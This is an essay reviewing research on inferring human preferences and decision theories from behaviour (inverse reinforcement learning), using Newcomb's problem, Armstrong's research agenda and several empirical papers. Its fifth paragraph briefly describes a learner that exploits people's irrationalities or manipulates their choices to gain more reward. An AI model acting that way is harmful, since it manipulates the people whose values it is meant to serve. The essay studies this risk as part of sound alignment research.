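Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions to choose between compatible pairs of planner and reward. The pairs predict the same behaviour, so no observation can supply these assumptions. Their example is a contestant in a spelling bee who makes a mistake, swears, calls herself an idiot and blushes. We would infer that she wanted to spell the word correctly, but her reactions also fit a planner that makes her fail on purpose and then act ashamed. To use these reactions, a learner must assume that expressions of regret are evidence of what people want. It must also avoid treating the absence of regret as the goal, or it might stop people from expressing regret.

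Even assumptions that seem obvious can mislead the learner. One commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggested assuming that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. Another replied that people might unknowingly be making the future worse than random actions would, and the learner would then conclude that they wanted a terrible future. Armstrong agreed that simple constraints rule out many reward functions, including the degenerate ones, but thought far too many bad ones would remain. Experiments in which a learner chooses from a few realistic planners have worked fairly well, but the short list of planners is itself a normative assumption.

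Armstrong tried to supply better assumptions in version 0.9 of a research agenda, which he published in June 2019. It starts from "partial preferences", comparisons people make in their minds between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. The agenda treats these comparisons as preferences by definition, which is a normative assumption. It avoids the impossibility result by using facts about a person's thinking as well as her behaviour. If the woman in Newcomb's problem imagines leaving with $1,000,000 or with $1,000 and prefers the million, the learner can conclude, without knowing her decision theory, that she wants money.

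The learner would collect these comparisons by asking short hypothetical questions that do not steer the answers. It would then weight the comparisons by strength, group similar ones and combine them into a single utility function. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply, describes this as working from the highest level of preferences downwards. The plan depends on knowing which brain activity represents money, or being rich. This is the same problem as knowing what the variables in Alice's program mean. Armstrong put the chance that this route could lead to safe AI at 10 per cent or a little more.

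Even a correct separation of preferences from planning would carry risks. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI that learns people's irrationalities can exploit them. Armstrong and Mindermann had already noted that a program that maximises an imperfect planner's reward can get more of it by controlling the planner's actions. If the program had learned that a two-boxer wanted money and that one-boxers usually left richer, it would have an incentive to make her take one box.

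By 2022 Armstrong was working on how to extend a goal to situations that its designers had not foreseen. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, he describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people captioned "happy" and unsmiling people captioned "sad". When it later finds that it can change the captions, it has to determine whether its goal concerned the faces or the words. Armstrong calls this breakdown "model splintering". In his approach, the AI detects that the two features no longer correlate and produces several candidate goals.

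Armstrong hoped this would reduce the number of assumptions people had to write down. An AI trained on videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to produce more such videos, since that explanation fits the data best. Armstrong's "strong belief" was that, once its designers ruled this out, the next-best explanation would be close to actual human happiness. He had been less hopeful about planner–reward pairs, where he expected that ruling out the degenerate ones would leave others nearly as bad. The difference is that people have already labelled the videos, which tells the AI which examples count as happiness. Armstrong said he had not proved the claim, and he thought experiments were better suited than theory to finding out how easily concepts extend. The experiments he described involved classifying images, and he had yet to extend them to reinforcement learning.

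Newcomb's problem involves a similar split. CDT and EDT usually agree, so training on ordinary choices gives a learner little basis for distinguishing them. If someone leaves $1,000 behind, a learner of the kind Armstrong describes should keep both interpretations of her choice open. It would still need a person's input or another assumption to determine which one was right.

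## Can a learner infer the decision theory and the preferences together?

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner cannot infer a person's planner and reward function from behaviour without further assumptions. With some assumptions a learner can do better, and a list of planners containing only CDT and FDT would cover both people in the Newcomb example. In *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning*, agilecaveman considers six possible fixes. One is to estimate the decision theory along with the reward, and the other five are meant to make this unnecessary.

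### Fixes that avoid the question

The learner might recognise one-boxing as profitable because agent1 makes more money in the long run. agilecaveman agrees that she earns more, but replies that the learner is judging only whether she should take the second box now that she is standing in front of it. The learner could also imagine her deciding what kind of agent to be, instead of how many boxes to take. agilecaveman objects that this "feels like assuming FDT". The objection is fair, because both approaches lead the learner to interpret agent1 correctly but agent2 wrongly.

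A learner could infer something about a person's preferences from a choice of what kind of agent to be, if the person really made that choice. Suppose that a woman must swallow one of two pills before Omega makes its prediction. One will make her take one box and the other will make her take both. Her choice of pill affects the prediction, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the one-box pill to anyone who wants money. But the learner has to see that choice. Most two-boxers have never been offered the pills, so the learner cannot assume that they chose to be two-boxers.

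Two other fixes rely on ordinary choices. In the first, the learner would use only simple hypothetical cases, in which nobody predicts anything and the three theories agree. agilecaveman doubts that such cases can capture everything people value. They are probably enough to infer that someone likes money, but they are less promising for inferring how much someone values trust or loyalty, which matter most among people who anticipate what others will do.

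Alternatively, the learner could average over many situations, which agilecaveman says would work only if Newcomb's problems do not dominate. The Boltzmann learner described earlier considers only "likes money" and "dislikes money". Its odds that the agent likes money rise by a factor of about 2.7 each time she accepts an ordinary $1,000, and fall by the same factor each time she leaves $1,000 in box B. It therefore reaches the right answer if the ordinary choices outnumber the Newcomb ones.

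Philosophers have not settled how common Newcomb-like problems are, which one commenter asked about. Neal cites a 1979 paper, "Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb Problem", and a 2018 chapter, "Does Newcomb's problem actually exist". Their frequency matters less because ordinary planning errors also mislead a learner. In the other commenter's example, people underestimate how long a task will take, and the learner infers that they enjoy missing deadlines.

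The learner might also read the agent's internal evaluations, although agilecaveman considers this circular because those evaluations are close to what the learner is trying to find. But the learner could read how much money she expects from each choice rather than how much she values the money. An FDT agent expects far more money from one box than from two, while a CDT agent expects $1,000 more from two. These estimates would reveal her theory whether or not she wanted money. The learner would still have to find the estimates in her head and recognise them as sums of money, which is the obstacle Armstrong's research agenda faces.

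### Learning the theory from two choices

The remaining fix is for the learner to model the agent's decision theory too. agilecaveman calls this a hard problem and points out that a learner that assumes everyone follows FDT would misread anyone who doesn't. The post does not work through a case where the learner succeeds, but one is easy to construct.

Suppose the learner knows that a woman follows either CDT or FDT, that she cares only about money, and that she either always wants more or always wants less. It also knows that neither her theory nor her preference changes. It watches her make two choices. She first decides whether to accept $1,000 with no predictor involved, and then she faces Newcomb's problem.

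| What she is like | Free $1,000 | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, wants more money | Takes it | Takes both boxes |
| FDT, wants more money | Takes it | Takes one box |
| CDT, wants less money | Refuses it | Takes one box |
| FDT, wants less money | Refuses it | Takes both boxes |

Each row has a different pair of choices, so the two choices together identify both her theory and her preference. If she takes the free $1,000, she wants money, because under either theory she would otherwise refuse it. The number of boxes she takes in Newcomb's problem then shows which theory she follows. Her choice in Newcomb's problem alone would leave two possible combinations of theory and preference.

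The learner can relax some of these assumptions by watching more choices. Suppose it also considers a CDT agent who wants exactly $1,000,000. She would take one box, and she would also accept the free $1,000 if she started with little. To rule her out, someone could offer another $1,000 after she has left with the million.

It is harder to allow for someone who values taking one box for its own sake. A CDT agent who wants money, but would pay $5,000 for the pleasure of leaving box B behind, makes the same two choices as an FDT agent. The learner could raise the amount in box B to see when she switches to two boxes. Let a be the predictor's accuracy. An FDT agent switches when box B holds more than

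(2a − 1) × $1,000,000

The FDT agent switches at $980,000 when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate and at $500,000 when it is 75 per cent accurate. A CDT agent with a fixed liking for taking one box would switch at the same amount in both cases, so varying the accuracy would distinguish the two agents. But if the CDT agent's liking can vary arbitrarily with the accuracy, some CDT agent will always switch exactly when the FDT agent does.

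Negated planners cause a worse problem. An agent who wants less money and always does the opposite of what FDT recommends will take the free $1,000 and then one-box. In every other decision problem, she also chooses the same way as an FDT agent who wants more money, so no further choice can tell them apart.

If the learner adds EDT to its list, it can still tell that she wants money, but one-boxing no longer reveals her theory. The smoking lesion problem separates EDT from FDT, although the learner would first need to know that she likes smoking. A version with money avoids this. In it, a gene makes carriers likely to accept $1,000 and leaves most of them with $1,000,000 in medical bills, whatever they decide. An agent using standard EDT would refuse the $1,000, because accepting it is evidence of having the gene, while one using CDT or FDT would accept it. Her choices in this problem and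 Newcomb's problem together show which of the three theories she uses.

### Misspecification and unidentifiability

The learner in the post fails because of misspecification, meaning that the possibilities it considers don't include the way agent1 chooses. Adding FDT solves this. The learner that allows for any liking for one box has a different problem, unidentifiability. It considers the true explanation, but also a false one that fits all possible behaviour equally well. Adding more possibilities cannot solve this problem, because the false explanation would remain, and can cause it by introducing such an explanation.

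A wider set of models can help with ordinary biases too. In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans consider Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. One learner assumes that she is rational apart from random mistakes. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she does the work on the last day, it attributes her choices mostly to noise and returns roughly to its starting estimate. A second learner also allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overweight immediate costs and rewards, and never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

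The learner can also be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours may conclude that she likes walking.

A learner can predict someone's behavior accurately and still have the wrong explanation for it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A learner that infers her real goal, but makes a few mistakes about how she pursues it, may score lower. Similarly, a learner that correctly inferred that someone follows FDT, but misjudged how accurate she thought the predictor was, could score lower than one with the wrong explanation.

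A bias can even help the learner infer preferences, provided the learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent would move away from a dangerous hole regardless of what the nearby rewards were worth. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner which reward the agent values more.

### Learning how people plan

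A learner could try to infer a person's whole way of planning from data instead of listing possible biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network designed to imitate the steps of planning. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, but this was not enough by itself, because an agent that minimises the negated reward would behave identically. They therefore tried two further assumptions.

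Their first method assumes that the learner knows what the person wanted in some tasks. The learner uses those tasks to learn the planner, then uses the planner to infer rewards in other tasks. Similarly, the free $1,000 is used to establish a preference before Newcomb's problem is used to identify a decision theory. The second method has no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

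Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting. Each type also had a noisy version. Each method received 8,000 examples of behaviour, and the first also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score was the share of the available reward that an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward.

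| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both, without that starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the network was only an approximate planner, which lowered its scores. When the agent was optimal, a learner with an exact planning model scored 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the first method. The exact model also did well with several of the biased agents, but scored only 8.7 per cent when an otherwise optimal agent made Boltzmann mistakes.

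The last row of the table is an example of unidentifiability. Without the optimal starting point, the learner inferred almost nothing useful about what an optimal agent wanted, yet it correctly predicted the agent's moves 72.4 per cent of the time after the walls had changed. No other method exceeded 63.6 per cent.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples whose rewards are known. On the grids from the 2019 study, the network scored close to the maximum for every type of agent. It also inferred rewards for a simulated robot's pick-and-place task, only from gestures that reached towards the goal. A robot trained on those rewards covered about 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards.

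Such a learner might handle Newcomb's problem without any concept of a decision theory. It would need examples of people with known preferences facing the problem, and knowledge of those preferences would replace Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. People would also have to behave the same way after training as they did in the examples. They might not if they knew that a learner was watching and would later reward them.

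### How wrong can the model be?

Any model of human choice will be wrong in some respects, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work this out for the standard models of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Skalse explained the results in a series of posts in February 2025. In the introduction, *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, he writes that IRL may be feasible if errors in the inferred reward stay in proportion to errors in the model, but that otherwise "we should probably give up on IRL".

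Skalse and Abate call a planner a "behavioural model". In *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a post about the paper, Skalse counts the transition model as part of the behavioural model. The paper's results therefore cover a learner that is wrong about what two-boxing would have paid.

The main positive result concerns a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality. Let F be the set of behavioural models that, for every reward function, give every action a positive probability and satisfy the following condition in every state s:

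argmaxₐ π(a | s) = argmaxₐ Q\*(s, a)

In other words, the most likely actions are exactly the optimal ones. Suppose the agent actually follows some other behavioural model, g. By the theorem, the learner is guaranteed to infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one if and only if g belongs to F. The learner can therefore be wrong about how often the agent makes mistakes, as long as the best action is always the most likely.

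A one-boxer who wants money violates this condition if the learner assumes CDT, because she usually takes one box even though the learner calculates a higher Q\* for two-boxing. If the learner instead calculates Q\* from the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, the one-boxer satisfies the condition and a two-boxer violates it. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, as the one in the post does, has no such guarantee under any misspecification.

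Errors in the transition model are especially serious. Skalse and Abate prove that nearly any sensible behavioural model loses the guarantee if the learner has the wrong transition model. They later found that even small errors can do substantial harm, contrary to what they had expected. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. However small the error in the transition model, Skalse and Abate cannot guarantee a bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one.

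For example, if the learner thinks a coin is fair, a reward of 1,000,000 for heads and −1,000,000 for tails averages zero, so the learner could add it to a person's reward function without changing what it expects her to do. But if the coin actually lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time, the extra reward averages 2,000 per toss and may outweigh everything else she cares about.

This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate say that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid it. For instance, a learner that knew people cared only about their winnings could not add a separate reward for the coin. But the designer has to be sure not to rule out the true reward. CDT and FDT already differ greatly on what two-boxing would have paid, so a tolerance for small errors would not be enough.

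### Work since 2025

A non-exhaustive search for papers since January 2025 on IRL and Newcomb-like choices found none that treats the agent's decision theory as unknown. Several papers infer something else about how an agent chooses.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) comes close to the two-choice example. It considers agents for whom gathering information takes effort, and infers both that effort and their preferences from behaviour in at least two environments. It produces a range of possible answers instead of a single one. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers the limits of an agent's memory from its behaviour, but assumes that both the agent and the learner know how the environment works. That knowledge would not be enough in Newcomb's problem.

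Another approach adjusts β, which sets how reliable the learner assumes people are. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β between responses, so that people's judgements count for less where bias is likely. This could make a learner that assumes CDT less certain that a one-boxer dislikes money, but her choice still could not count as evidence that she likes it, because at any positive β the learner treats the action that CDT ranks higher as more likely.

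A good statistical fit would not reveal the mistake either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the standard maximum-entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If someone usually takes one box and occasionally takes both, the model can fit her behaviour perfectly with a reward for leaving box B behind.

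*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a general framework in which a learner can estimate any parameter of a planner, such as biased beliefs or a limited ability to process information. The choice between CDT and FDT could be another parameter, but none of the planners listed in the paper includes it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers IRL in environments where a hidden factor affects both an expert's actions and the outcomes, as in Newcomb's problem. The learner starts with a causal diagram of the environment and looks for a policy that does well even under the worst of the candidate reward functions. This method does not infer which decision theory the expert follows.

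If a learner could arrange its own tests, it would not have to wait for someone to meet a predictor. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) describes a learner that chooses interactions to reveal what another agent wants, but it assumes that the agent is approximately optimal. To learn the agent's decision theory as well, a learner could offer the free $1,000 and then vary the predictor's accuracy and the amount in box B. It would still need some limit on how much people might value one-boxing for its own sake.
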